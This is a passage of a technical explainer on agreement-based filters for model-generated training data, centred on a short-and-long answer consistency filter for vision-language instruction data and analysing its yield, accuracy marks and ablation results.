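# Filtering model-generated training data by agreement between answers: effects on accuracy, variety and confident errors

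## Synthetic instruction data and the idea of an agreement filter

An agreement filter is a rule for cleaning training data written by a language model. The model answers the same question two or more times, and the filter keeps the question and its answer only if the answers agree. Developers use these filters because a model can write far more question-answer pairs than people can check, and many of the pairs are wrong.

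### Instruction data

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, where it learns to predict the next word over a vast body of ordinary text. A second, much smaller round of training teaches it to respond to requests. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, call this round instruction tuning. This round uses instruction data, which pairs an instruction, often a question, with a response.

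Training on instruction data lowers −log p(y | x), where x is an instruction, y is the response in the data, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to y given x. This makes the model more likely to produce y when it reads x or a similar instruction. The formula doesn't depend on whether y is correct, so the model learns wrong responses in the same way as right ones.

### Why models write the data

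*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) defines synthetic data as training data produced by an automated pipeline. The term does not mean that the data is fake, and the data may be good or bad. The generator is the model that writes the data, and the trained model is the one that learns from it, though one model sometimes does both. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that synthetic data has gone from a niche technique to a core part of training, and warns that it inherits the generator's errors.

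Cost explains much of the shift. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts a human example at about $1.30 and a synthetic one at about one cent. These were preference pairs (two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one), and the human price is an estimate based on an older project's payments to crowdworkers, but the gap is too wide for either caveat to matter much. On helpfulness, synthetic data matched or beat human data at every equal budget the paper tested. Human data overtook it only at $13,000, and only for two of the three base models. On summarization, human data never caught up.

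The saving depends on which model is used, though. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) puts the price of an example at about £0.41 when three crowdworkers label it, at most $0.0025 when a model on one's own hardware does, and about $0.36 when a top commercial model does. The big savings therefore come from small models, which also make more mistakes.

Privacy is another reason to generate data with open-source models. A hospital or factory may be unwilling to send its images to an outside company's model, and experts who could write the questions by hand are scarce. In *On Domain-Adaptive Post-Training for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore used only open-source models to generate their data on medicine, food and satellite imagery. Those models lack expertise in these fields, so some of their answers are bound to be wrong.

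### One question, from generation to training

In an invented example, a mapping company wants a vision-language model, one that reads images as well as text, to answer questions about aerial photographs. It has a photograph captioned "Fishing harbor with two fuel tanks beside the quay." The generator receives both and writes the question "How many fuel tanks stand beside the quay?" with the answer "Two."

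A filter then accepts or rejects the pair. An accepted pair goes into the training set. The trained model receives the photograph and the question, and training raises the probability of "Two." Cheng and colleagues compute the loss only on the response, as is usual, so the model is trained to answer the question but not to write it.

### Three faults in a synthetic pair

Suppose the generator mistakes a water tank for a fuel tank and answers "Three." That is a wrong answer to a good question.

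Now suppose it asks, "How many of the fuel tanks are full?" The photograph cannot settle this, so no answer deserves a place in the training set. Questions of this kind are ill-posed. Shen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, call a math question valid if its conditions are clear, it is well-defined and free of contradictions, and someone can solve it. They sort the failures into five types:

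- stray instructions or answers inside the question
- language and formatting errors
- a single impossible condition, such as a negative area
- conditions that contradict each other
- missing conditions

When models were asked to write new math questions, fewer than 30% of the raw questions from general-purpose models such as GPT-4o were flawed. The benchmark published from this work has 39.5% flawed questions because it was selected for flaws. Bad questions can outnumber bad answers. *When2Call* (2025), a test of when models should use software tools, reports a manual check of a sample of its synthetic data, in which 94% of the answers but only 82% of the questions were sound.

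The last fault is harder to spot because the answer is right even though the reasoning is worthless. The generator might write, "Harbors of this size always have two tanks, so there are two." Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read math solutions line by line and found many with correct final answers but skipped steps, logical errors, miscalculations or misread concepts. These flawed solutions were more common on harder problems, and drawing more samples from the model did not get rid of them. They point out that synthetic math data is often filtered by checking only the final answer, so such solutions enter the training set as good examples. A model trained on them learns little about how to reach the answer.

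Disagreement between answers can expose a mistake that the generator makes only some of the time. If three attempts give "two," "three" and "two," at least one is wrong, although the mismatch does not show which. An agreement filter does not catch self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that the model gives every time.

Ill-posed questions often produce disagreement because they don't determine a single answer. But the generator may make the same guess each time, and then the filter keeps the bad question. *SwS* (2025), a pipeline that wrote a million synthetic math problems, ran a separate quality check on the questions, which rejected 78% of those that reached it. It also dropped any question whose most frequent answer made up less than half of the samples.

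Answers to hard questions also vary, so disagreement is not a clear sign of a bad question. *SPARQ* (2025) reports that synthetic problems are more likely to be invalid the harder they are to solve, but it counted a problem as valid only if a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached the same answer. A sound problem would therefore have counted as invalid if either model made a mistake.

As for bad reasoning behind a right answer, a filter that compares only final answers cannot detect it at all.

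### Checking answers without a human

For code, a developer can run the program against tests. This is about as reliable as automatic checking gets, but another model usually writes the tests. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) uses the term "verification ceiling" for the limit that the checker places on the quality of the data. It cites an earlier comparison in which filtering with model-written tests brought no improvement over not filtering.

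A script can check a response to an exam question against the published answer, but a newly generated question has no published answer. Sometimes the source material contains the answer. The harbor's caption, for example, gives the number of tanks but not the color of the boats.

A developer can also ask a judge model to grade each pair. Patel and colleagues did this for a dataset of more than a billion pairs, keeping those that a small judge scored at least 4 out of 5. It helped that their answers consisted mostly of passages copied from human-written documents. When the generator composes the answer itself, the judge needs knowledge of the subject. *Synthetic Data for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a judge with the same blind spots as the generator may reinforce its errors.

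The remaining option is to filter by agreement between answers. One method, called self-consistency, samples several answers from the generator and takes a majority vote. Another, style agreement, asks for the answer in different forms, such as a short phrase and a full explanation, and compares them. A third gives the generator its own question again without the answer and compares its new answer with the original. *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023) used this third method with GPT-4 and discarded every pair where the two answers differed.

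An agreement filter is attractive because comparing two answers takes much less knowledge than answering the question. Someone who cannot read a biopsy slide can still see that "benign" and "malignant" conflict. The filter needs no tests, answer key or specialist, only some extra computing, and it works on any question whose answers one can compare. But it measures how consistently the generator answers, which is only a proxy for whether the answers are true. *SAGE* (2026), which builds medical question-answer data, describes voting as a confidence filter that does not guarantee factual accuracy.

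### Yield, kept accuracy and recall

Yield is the share of generated pairs that a filter keeps. Kept accuracy is the share of kept pairs whose answer is correct. Recall of correct pairs is the share of all correct pairs that the filter keeps. The invented counts below are for two filters applied to the same 1,000 generated pairs, 600 of which are correct. The loose filter keeps a pair if at least two of three sampled answers match, and the strict one requires all three to match.

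| | Correct | Wrong | Total | Yield | Kept accuracy | Recall of correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | – | 60% | – |
| Loose filter keeps | 430 | 70 | 500 | 50% | 86% | 72% |
| Strict filter keeps | 285 | 15 | 300 | 30% | 95% | 48% |

Moving from the loose filter to the strict one raises kept accuracy from 86% to 95%. It also throws away another 145 correct pairs, so that more than half of the good data is gone. **A filter can raise kept accuracy while lowering recall, and a report that gives only kept accuracy hides the loss.**

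Recall equals yield times kept accuracy, divided by the accuracy before filtering. For the strict filter that is 0.30 × 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.48. Measuring yield only requires counting the kept pairs, and checking some of them by hand lets you estimate kept accuracy. Recall also requires checking some discarded pairs by hand, which is easy to skip because nobody plans to use them. "Correct" here refers to the final answer, so a pair with a right answer and nonsense reasoning still counts as correct.

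The yields in the table are realistic. In *FLAMES*, Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025) sampled three solutions to each of 150,000 synthetic math problems. Requiring all three to match kept 30% of the problems, and requiring two kept 60%. The researchers caution that such filters may also remove legitimate problems, especially the harder ones.

### Where the idea came from

Filtering by agreement is older than the chatbots that now write most synthetic instruction data. In *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019) generated reading-comprehension questions with a "round trip." One model picked a possible answer out of a passage, such as "1903" from a text about baseball. Another wrote a question to fit it, such as "When did the Red Sox first go to the World Series?" A third tried to answer the question from the passage without being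 told the first model's answer. If it also answered "1903," the researchers kept the example.

From 8 million passages they kept 2.4 million questions in one style (30%) and 3.2 million in another (40%). Unusually, they also checked some of the discarded examples. Of 46 kept examples, 39% were correct, against 16% of 44 discarded ones. These figures and the yields suggest that roughly a quarter of the examples were correct before filtering and that the filter kept between half and three-fifths of the correct ones, though samples this small allow only a rough estimate. The filter improved the data a good deal, but most of the kept examples were still wrong. Models trained on the filtered data nonetheless did better than models trained on the unfiltered data.

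*PROMPTAGATOR* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applied the round-trip check to search. A language model wrote a search query for each document, and the researchers kept the query only if a search model ranked that document first. Filtering improved results on 8 of 11 datasets, and the average gain across all 11 was 2.5 points on a standard 100-point measure of ranking quality. Most of the removed queries were too general or mentioned things absent from the document, but filtering also removed some good ones because the search model ranked another document higher. The search model had learned from the same noisy queries that it then filtered, so it was a less independent check than the 2019 checker, which had learned from questions that people wrote and answered. The researchers were surprised that filtering still worked.

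Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced voting the same year, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, as a way to answer questions rather than to clean data. They sampled 40 worked solutions to each problem and took the most frequent final answer. They reasoned that a hard problem can usually be solved in several ways that all reach its one right answer, while mistaken solutions reach different answers. On a set of grade-school math problems, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Dropping the questions on which no answer wins clearly turns the vote into a filter.

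The method was less suited to instruction data, where many useful responses are paragraphs. A program can count votes for "18" or for option B, but two paragraphs that make the same point in different words do not match. The 2022 paper suggested that voting could extend to open-ended text, given a good way to tell whether two answers agree or contradict each other. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to do this by comparing a short answer with a long one.

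## Building a filter from a short and a long answer

Cheng and colleagues based their filter on the idea that if a model can answer a question, it should be able to answer it in a phrase and also explain it, and the phrase should follow from the explanation. The pipeline dates from November 2024, with a revision in August 2025, and the team has released the generator and its code. To reproduce the pipeline, one must train a generator, run it on captioned images, filter the output with a second model and join the remaining answers.

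### Training a generator to answer twice

The researchers fine-tuned an open vision-language model to write a question about an image and answer it twice. Each example in the seed data they used for this pairs an input, an image with its caption, with an output, a triplet of an instruction, a precise response (the short answer) and an informative response (the longer, explained one). The seed data covers 191 tasks and 20 image domains, and this variety is useful because the model must later write questions about specialist images.

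The researchers replaced the image with a blank in one example in ten. A sensible question about a blank image has to come from the caption, so these examples push the generator to use the caption. This bias is reasonable in a specialist field, because a model that cannot interpret a tissue slide can often still interpret the pathologist's caption.

The released model, AdaptLLM's *visual instruction synthesizer*, has about 8 billion parameters and belongs to the LLaVA-NeXT family of open vision-language models. Its prompt contains the image and the request "Describe the image," with the caption filled in as the model's reply. The prompt ends at the start of a new user turn, so the model continues by writing what a user might ask next. It writes "Answer with a precise response," followed by a question and a short answer, and then "Answer with an informative response," followed by the same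 question and a long answer.

The sample code rejects some outputs before checking their content. An output fails if it reaches the limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) before it is complete, or if the question is not identical, character for character, in both places. If the generator asks "How many fuel tanks are there?" the first time and "How many tanks are there?" the second, the image yields no triplet. This is strict, but a small change in wording can change the right answer, and comparing answers to two different questions would be pointless. The code stops at the first match, so each image yields at most one triplet.

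### The judge

The researchers then prompt Llama-3-8B, a small text-only language model from Meta, to label each triplet as consistent, inconsistent or open, based on whether a reader could infer the precise answer from the informative one. In an example from the prompt, one answer gives the number of chairs as "two" and the other as "four," so the triplet is inconsistent.

For the harbor photograph, the short answer "Two" and the long answer "Two fuel tanks stand beside the quay, close to a crane" would be consistent. An open triplet has a question with no single answer, such as a request for a poem about the harbor. A short poem and a long one don't contradict each other, but neither follows from the other. The filter discards open triplets along with inconsistent ones, so a larger share of the remaining data has questions with a definite short answer.

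The released code uses the plain version of Llama-3-8B, not the one Meta tuned to follow instructions. A plain model continues text in the pattern it has just read, so the examples in the prompt largely determine what counts as consistent. Someone moving the filter to a new field should write new examples, including awkward ones, such as whether "4 cm" is consistent with "3.8 cm" or "pneumonia" with "an infection of the lung." The second pair is a good test of the one-way rule because pneumonia is a lung infection, but not every lung infection is pneumonia. A long answer that mentions only a lung infection therefore does not support the short answer "pneumonia."

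The judge does not receive the image. This lets a small text model do the job with little compute, but the judge cannot check either answer against the image.

The test also runs in one direction only. The short answer must follow from the long one, but nothing else in the long answer has to be true. Suppose the generator writes, "Two fuel tanks stand beside the quay. They hold diesel and date from the 1960s." The judge should accept this as support for "Two," and the diesel and the date go into the training set unchecked. A long answer may contain half a dozen claims, of which the filter tests one. **Kept accuracy measured on the short answers therefore says little about the rest of the text, which makes up most of what the trained model learns to write.**

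### Two answers that are not independent

The generator writes the short answer first and has it in context while writing the long one. If it has written "Three," it is likely to describe three tanks, because language models tend to continue a text in keeping with what is already there. Agreement between the two answers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between answers written independently. If the long answer always echoed the short one, every triplet with a definite answer would pass and the filter would not help catch mistakes.

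A contradiction, however, is worth taking seriously, because it means the generator failed to stay consistent with an answer it had just written.

A developer could reduce the long answer's tendency to repeat the short one by generating it in a separate run, where the model sees the question but not the short answer. Cheng and colleagues generate the whole triplet in one output, which takes less compute. Their filter differs in this way from self-consistency, which samples each answer separately.

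Even if the two answers came from separate runs, both would still draw on the caption. This usually helps, because someone who knew what the image showed may have written it. But suppose the harbor's caption is "Quay after the removal of the second fuel tank." A model that reads this carelessly could conclude that there are two tanks. The short answer would then be "Two," the long answer would describe a pair of tanks, and the judge would find no conflict.

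Captions can also contain details that the image does not show. AdaptLLM's sample input is a photograph of strawberry waffles, captioned with the entire recipe, including four teaspoons of baking powder. A generator could produce a question about how much baking powder the waffles need and answer it correctly twice. The triplet would pass, even though the answer is not visible in the photograph, which is all that the trained model will normally have. To catch this fault, a filter has to rerun the question with the caption hidden.

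### Joining the answers

Cheng and colleagues combine the two surviving answers into one response, with the long answer as the reasoning and the short one as the conclusion. This is why the judge checks that the short answer follows from the long one.

The generator gave its answer first and then wrote an explanation to go with it, whereas the trained model learns to write the explanation first and reach the answer from there. The explanation may still be sound, but it is not a record of how the generator arrived at the answer.

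Whether such explanations help depends on how good they are. Acuna, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Long Grounded Thoughts*, trained a model on 750,000 visual questions in several formats. Training on short reasoning written by a vision-language model gave worse results than training on bare answers. Longer reasoning, which a stronger text model had extended from the short version, gave consistent gains. They suspect that poor reasoning does harm. Their short reasoning differs from Cheng's informative responses, so the result does not carry over directly. Still, a developer should train once on the short answers alone before assuming that the explanations help.

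### Cost and yield

On one A100, an Nvidia data-center GPU, the pipeline takes about 10 hours to generate triplets for 100,000 image-caption pairs and about 2.5 hours to filter them, or about 0.45 seconds per pair in total. Filtering takes only a quarter as long as generation because the judge processes two answers and outputs little more than a label.

The researchers ran the pipeline on four collections, of which two were medical, one held food images and one held satellite images. The yields below are calculated from the researchers' counts.

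| Images | Image-caption pairs | Kept after filtering | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, first collection | 470,000 | 150,000 | 32% |
| Medicine, second collection | 510,000 | 144,000 | 28% |
| Food | 130,000 | 32,000 | 25% |
| Satellite | 40,000 | 15,000 | 38% |
| All four | 1,150,000 | 341,000 | 30% |

At a yield of 30%, a set of 100,000 kept examples needs about 340,000 captioned images and 42 hours on one GPU. The computing time is modest, but images may be scarce, since a hospital or a survey office has only so many with usable captions and the filter leaves about seven in ten without a synthetic question. Running the generator again on the rejected images, with some randomness in its choice of words, might recover some of them, but it would also give the generator more chances to produce a wrong answer that happens to pass.

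These percentages depend on how many pairs were dropped for malformed output, open questions or conflicting answers. Developers should count the three separately, because each calls for a different remedy. Malformed outputs suggest a problem with the prompt or the length limit. Many open questions mean that the generator is producing requests for poems and descriptions, which may be good training data. Only conflicts are a sign of errors in the answers. Satellite images have the highest yield in the table, but this alone does not show that the generator understands them best.

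### Taking the short answer from somewhere else

Some filters described as consistency filters do not compare answers. *DICS*, a method for choosing image-instruction data, scores how well the instruction fits the image and how well the response fits the instruction. But several pipelines from 2025 and 2026 do compare a newly written answer with an earlier one, and most of them take the two from different sources. This prevents the new answer from echoing the earlier one, provided that the model writing the new answer cannot see it.

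Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Bee*, started from about 24 million image-text pairs in public datasets, many with only brief answers. They deleted phrases such as "Answer directly" from the instructions and had Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model from Alibaba, write a step-by-step response. The 72-billion-parameter version of the same model then compared the new response's conclusion with the dataset's original answer. For factual questions the two had to match precisely. For open questions they only had to agree in theme and meaning, so this filter can keep open questions, which Cheng and colleagues discard.

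When the answers do not match, Zhang and colleagues pass the question to a stronger commercial model, which writes a much longer solution, and then repeat the comparison. They remove the question only if the answers fail to match again, because the first mismatch may mean that the question was too hard for the first model, and hard questions are valuable. The finished dataset contains about 12.1 million shorter explanations and 2.9 million long ones, though some of the long ones answer questions that the researchers had picked out as difficult from the start.

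Zhang and colleagues complain that public datasets contain factual errors, but their check still relies on the public answer being correct. When that answer is wrong, the check rejects correct answers from both the first model and the stronger model tried after it, and accepts an answer that repeats the dataset's mistake.

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) collected exam-style questions from websites for *VisualWebInstruct*. More than half came without an answer, often because the site hid it behind a membership or a button, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write four answers to each question and then judge whether the conclusions agreed. They kept a question if at least three of the four answers agreed. About 257,000 of 361,000 questions passed, or 71%.

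Where the website gave an answer, a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared it with GPT-4o's. When the two conflicted, the website's answer replaced the generated one and the question stayed in the dataset. This makes sense if websites are more reliable than GPT-4o, which is plausible for textbook exercises and less so for a forum. The questions without a published answer got no outside check.

The 71% is hardly comparable with Cheng's 30%, because Jia's questions came from real exercises, had already passed a validity check and went to a far stronger model. In a trial by Zhang, 960,000 of 1.2 million raw pairs, or 80%, remained after all the filtering, but there too the questions already existed and the models were larger. One would expect a low yield when a small model has to generate questions about images it can barely interpret.

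### Letting other models answer

The second answer can also come from another model that sees the image. *CharTide* (2026), a pipeline for training models to turn charts into code, uses questions and answers that GPT-5 wrote about charts. An open model, Qwen3-VL-30B, answers the same questions from the original chart. If the two answers disagree, apart from small numerical differences, the pipeline drops the chart. About 20,000 questions remained.

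This check can catch errors that Cheng's judge cannot, because the second model reads the chart itself. It also discards every question that GPT-5 answered correctly and the weaker model did not, so the final questions cannot be much harder than those the weaker model can answer.

*DeepSketcher* (2025) uses a far more lenient filter. It starts from CoSyn-400K, a dataset of questions and answers written by language models. Three models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B) answer each question twice, and the filter keeps the question and its original answer if any of the six new answers matches the original.

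For illustration, suppose each attempt at a hard question has a 40% chance of finding the right answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of six succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95%, so the filter loses very few correct pairs. Now suppose the original answer is wrong because of a tempting mistake, which each attempt has a 10% chance of repeating. The chance that at least one of the six repeats it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, so nearly half of such errors would get through.

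Another step in *DeepSketcher* makes this worse. To keep only challenging questions, the pipeline has a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answer them all and discards those where its answer matches the stored one. If the stored answer is wrong, a correct answer from the small model won't match it, and the question stays in as a hard one. **Selecting questions that a model fails therefore also selects questions whose stored answers are wrong.** A developer who wants hard questions should apply a strict agreement filter before choosing them, or check a sample of the "hard" ones by hand.

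### When the short answer cannot lose

Cheng's judge has no reason to trust one answer over the other, whereas the final check in Acuna and colleagues' pipeline treats one answer as correct. A text model first writes multiple-choice questions and answers from a caption and a list of the objects in the image with their positions. Another text model checks these for factual and logical soundness. A vision-language model receives the image only after this check and writes its reasoning, which a stronger reasoning model extends. Finally, a small text model, which is told that the answer is always correct, checks that the reasoning supports it.

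That last check is good at removing reasoning that reaches a different conclusion, but it does not test whether the answer is correct. If the caption was wrong, the check rejects reasoning that describes the image accurately and keeps reasoning that supports the error. Only the earlier check can catch wrong answers, and it is also done without the image.

The reasoning model in the same project could not see images, so it worked from captions and kept writing phrases such as "the image description says." A model trained on this text would learn to cite a description that it never receives. The researchers used pattern-matching rules to block such phrases during generation. Anyone who grounds answers in captions should search the output for similar wording, because an answer that mentions the caption can still agree with one that doesn't, and so pass the filter.

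*S1-VL* (2026), a model for scientific questions that crops and edits images as it reasons, sets a stricter standard for the explanation. One of its six data filters removes a sample if the reasoning is incorrect, even when the final answer is right. This filter should reject "Harbors of this size always have two tanks, so there are two." Cheng's judge would accept it, because the short answer follows from the long one. The stricter rule is harder to apply, because deciding whether the sentence is a good reason takes some knowledge of harbors, while checking that "two" follows from it takes only reading.

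## What the short-and-long filter did to accuracy

Cheng and colleagues (Findings of EMNLP 2025) tested their filter in two ways. Annotators graded samples of the data before and after filtering, and the researchers compared the test scores of models trained with and without the filter. The filtered data did better in both tests, but it is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the filter, because the two sets of data also differed in other ways.

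### Marks before and after filtering

| | Medicine, before | Medicine, after | Food, before | Food, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the short answer | 64.3 | – | 77.2 | – |
| Accuracy of the long answer | 61.0 | – | 75.5 | – |
| Accuracy of the joined answer | – | 75.1 | – | 84.3 |
| Agreement between the two answers | 30.3 | 92.2 | 35.7 | 97.1 |

The accuracy figures are average marks out of 100, so 75.1 does not mean that 75.1% of the answers were right. Annotators marked 200 examples from each set on a five-point scale, and the researchers rescaled the averages.

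If the five marks count as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, an average of 75 could mean that three-quarters of the answers were perfect and the rest worthless, or that every answer was good but slightly flawed. The difference matters to a developer, because a quarter of the examples in the first case would teach something false, while none in the second would be badly wrong. With an average of 75.1, the share of answers with full marks could be anywhere from under 1% to 75.1%. A count of how many answers received each mark would show the actual share, and anyone who repeats the measurement should publish one.

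Agreement roughly tripled, but accuracy rose by only about a sixth in medicine and a tenth in food. A filter that selects for agreement is bound to raise it, so that row mostly confirms that the judge model worked as intended. Nearly all the surviving answers agreed with each other, yet the medical ones still lost a quarter of the available marks. Those losses must come from shared mistakes or from unchecked statements in the long answer.

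### How large the gain could be

Each set had only 200 examples, so chance could account for part of the gain. A reader can calculate the largest possible margin of error from the paper's averages, without the individual marks.

If marks are on a scale from 0 to 1 and their average is m, the average of the squared marks is at most m, because x² ≤ x for any x between 0 and 1. The variance is the average of the squared marks minus m², so it is at most m − m², or m(1 − m). It reaches this limit only if every answer gets either full marks or none, in which case m is the proportion of correct answers.

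For the medical data, compare the short answers before filtering with the joined answers after it. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is at most

√(0.643 × 0.357 ÷ 200 + 0.751 × 0.249 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.046.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 0.089, or 8.9 points. The same calculation for the other comparisons gives these results:

| Joined answer after filtering, compared with | Gain | Largest margin | Range |
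|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, short answer | 10.8 | ±8.9 | 1.9 to 19.7 |
| Medicine, long answer | 14.1 | ±9.0 | 5.1 to 23.1 |
| Food, short answer | 7.1 | ±7.7 | −0.6 to 14.8 |
| Food, long answer | 8.8 | ±7.8 | 1.0 to 16.6 |

Even on this pessimistic calculation, the medical gain is above zero, though it could be as small as two points or as large as twenty. On food, the gain over the short answers could just about be zero. The true margins of error are probably narrower, since annotators with five marks to choose from rarely use only the top and bottom ones. If the marks spread half as widely as they could, the margin on food would shrink to about 3.8 points and the gain would be above zero. The filtered data probably earned higher marks in both fields, but the 10.8-point gain is only a rough estimate.

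These margins cover only the chance involved in sampling examples, not mistakes by the annotators. The paper doesn't report how many annotators there were or what expertise they had. This matters most in medicine. An annotator who can't read a tissue slide has to rely on the caption, which the generator also relied on to write the answers. If the caption is misleading, the annotator may give full marks to a wrong answer.

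### What the marks compare

Before filtering, annotators marked short and long answers separately, but afterwards they marked a joined response containing both. A joined response might get a higher mark than a short answer alone because the explanation makes the short answer easier to accept, or a lower one because it contains more statements that can be wrong. The paper gives no marks for joined responses before filtering or for short answers alone after it, so the effect of joining is unknown.

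The filter also changed the mix of questions, because it removes open requests along with contradictions. If annotators tend to mark responses to open requests lower than definite answers, removing them raises the average even if the filter catches no errors.

Setting these problems aside, the marks also give a rough idea of what the filter threw away. In medicine its yield was 32%. If the kept pairs averaged 75.1 and all the pairs together averaged 64.3, the discarded ones must have averaged about 59:

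(64.3 − 0.32 × 75.1) ÷ 0.68 ≈ 59.

For food, where the filter kept 25%, the same calculation gives an average of about 75 for the discarded pairs, against 84.3 for the kept ones. The 32% and 25% are shares of all images, including any that never produced a usable triplet, so the filter kept a somewhat larger share of the triplets, and the discarded ones would have averaged lower than estimated. But even if the filter kept half of the medical triplets, the other half would have averaged about 53, which is far from worthless.

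The filter selected better data, but most of what it discarded was not much worse than what it kept. In medicine, the kept pairs earned about 37% of the marks the unfiltered data would have earned, while a random sample of the same size would have earned 32%.

### Training with and without the filter

More accurate data is useful only if it trains a better model. Cheng and colleagues tested the filter's effect on training with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to measure how much it contributes. They trained their 8-billion-parameter model on the filtered data and on two unfiltered versions, one with only the short answers and one with only the long answers. They scored each model on tests in each field.

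| Training data | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, answers joined | 58.3 | 42.0 |
| Unfiltered, short answers | 31.2 | 37.9 |
| Unfiltered, long answers | 44.4 | 37.6 |

Training on the filtered data gave higher accuracy than training on the short or long answers in both fields. In medicine, the gain was 27.1 points over the short answers and 13.9 over the long ones. In food, it was about four points, and some of that could be chance, since two training runs on the same data rarely give exactly the same score.

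The filtered medical run scored 14 to 27 points higher than the unfiltered runs, but its answers also differed from theirs in form. That difference could explain much of the apparent benefit of removing wrong answers. The two unfiltered runs used the same generator and differed in whether the model learned to write the short answer or the long one. That change alone moved the test score by 13.2 points, almost as much as the 13.9 points separating the better unfiltered run from the filtered one.

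The unfiltered runs also don't rank in the order that accuracy would predict. In medicine, the long answers had slightly lower marks than the short ones (61.0 against 64.3) but trained a model that scored 13 points higher on the test. The difference in marks is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the long answers were less accurate, but it is clearly too small to explain the difference in test scores.

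Form seems to matter much less on food, where the models trained on short and long answers scored nearly the same, at 37.9 and 37.6. The filter's four-point lead there is therefore less likely to come from form. Still, a joined answer gives the model both an explanation and a conclusion to learn, which neither unfiltered run does.

The unfiltered sets are also larger, up to about three times the size of the filtered set in medicine and four times in food. This could favor either side, because more examples usually help but many wrong ones may not. Filtering may also have raised the proportion of image captions in the training data, because AdaptLLM's code writes captions and synthetic questions to one file for a single round of training, and the filter removes questions.

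The paper reports no unfiltered run with joined answers, and no run on a random sample of unfiltered examples the same size as the filtered set. Leaving out the joined run is reasonable, because without a filter some joined responses would contradict themselves, such as by describing two fuel tanks and then concluding "Three." In that sense the filter and the joined format are one design, and the ablation is a fair test of that design as a whole. The result is encouraging for a developer who wants to copy the whole pipeline.

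Cheng's ablation is evidence for the combination of filtering and joining, so the gain cannot be credited to the filter alone. It does not show what adding a filter would do for a developer who already has a dataset in another format. The missing runs would not be hard to do with the released generator and code.

### Less accurate data that trained better models

Cheng and colleagues also compared their filtered data with three datasets that others had made in the same fields. Two were medical, one generated by OpenAI's GPT-4 and the other by GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that reads images. The third was about food and was generated using handwritten rules. Annotators rated all three as more accurate than the filtered data.

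| Rival data | Accuracy of rival data | Accuracy of filtered data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, medicine | 84.4 | 75.1 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4V, medicine | 87.5 | 79.6 | 7.9 |
| Hand-written rules, food | 98.7 | 84.3 | 14.4 |

These differences are unlikely to be due to sampling error, since the same worst-case calculation gives margins of 7.8, 7.2 and 5.3 points, all smaller than the differences. The filter narrowed the accuracy gap between the open-source generator's data and the rivals but did not close it.

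Yet in most of the comparisons, the less accurate data trained the better model. Cheng and colleagues say this is because the filtered data covers more kinds of task, contains harder questions and uses more specialist knowledge than the rival data.

The rule-made data scored almost perfectly on accuracy, but such data can teach a model little. Suppose a rule turns every captioned harbor photograph into the question "What does this picture show?" and copies the caption as the answer. If the captions are right, accuracy is close to 100%, but the model practices only one task. A million such pairs would not teach it to count tanks or to notice that a quay is too short for a ferry. Harder questions teach more, but the generator is also more likely to get them wrong, so choosing data purely by accuracy tends to favor easy questions.

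This explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm it. The datasets also differ in their questions, their answer formats and the models or rules that made them, and nobody varied accuracy alone. Answer format is an obvious alternative explanation, since it made a 13-point difference in medicine. A joined response ends with a short, definite answer, and a model that learns to do the same may score better on tests that expect short answers, even if it knows no more about medicine.

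It also doesn't follow that errors are harmless. The filtered data might have trained a still better model if it had kept the same variety and contained fewer mistakes. But the comparison does show that accuracy marks alone aren't enough to rank datasets. The rule-made data scored 14 marks higher on food and still trained a worse model, so a filter that raises accuracy by 7 marks doesn't guarantee a better model either.

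### Evidence from other groups

The evidence for this filter comes from the team that built it. No independent group appears to have replicated these measurements, and no published criticism of them has turned up. Other researchers have tested different agreement filters on model-written questions about images and found smaller gains.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Refinement of Vision-Language Models with Triangular Consistency*, had a model write questions and answers about unlabeled images. The model then regenerated each answer from only the image and question, and each question from only the image and answer. Each example's score was the square root of the product of two similarities, one between the original and regenerated questions and one between the original and regenerated answers, so an example needed both to match well to score highly. The filter kept the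 highest-scoring 20% of each type of data.

The researchers added 200,000 of these examples to the 665,000 on which LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, had originally trained. The 7-billion-parameter version improved on all eight benchmarks in their main comparison, with gains of 0.9 to 3.5 points on the seven that use a 100-point scale. Adding a million captions written by LLaVA-1.5 itself, five times as much data, led to lower scores than adding the filtered examples on seven of the eight. But captions and question-answer pairs are different kinds of data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect either.

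Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VeriSciQA*, came closer to isolating it. They wanted reliable questions about the figures in scientific papers. In a sample of 100 questions from ArXivQA, a large existing dataset written by models, they found 37 faulty ones, including 19 in which the question or answer did not match the figure.

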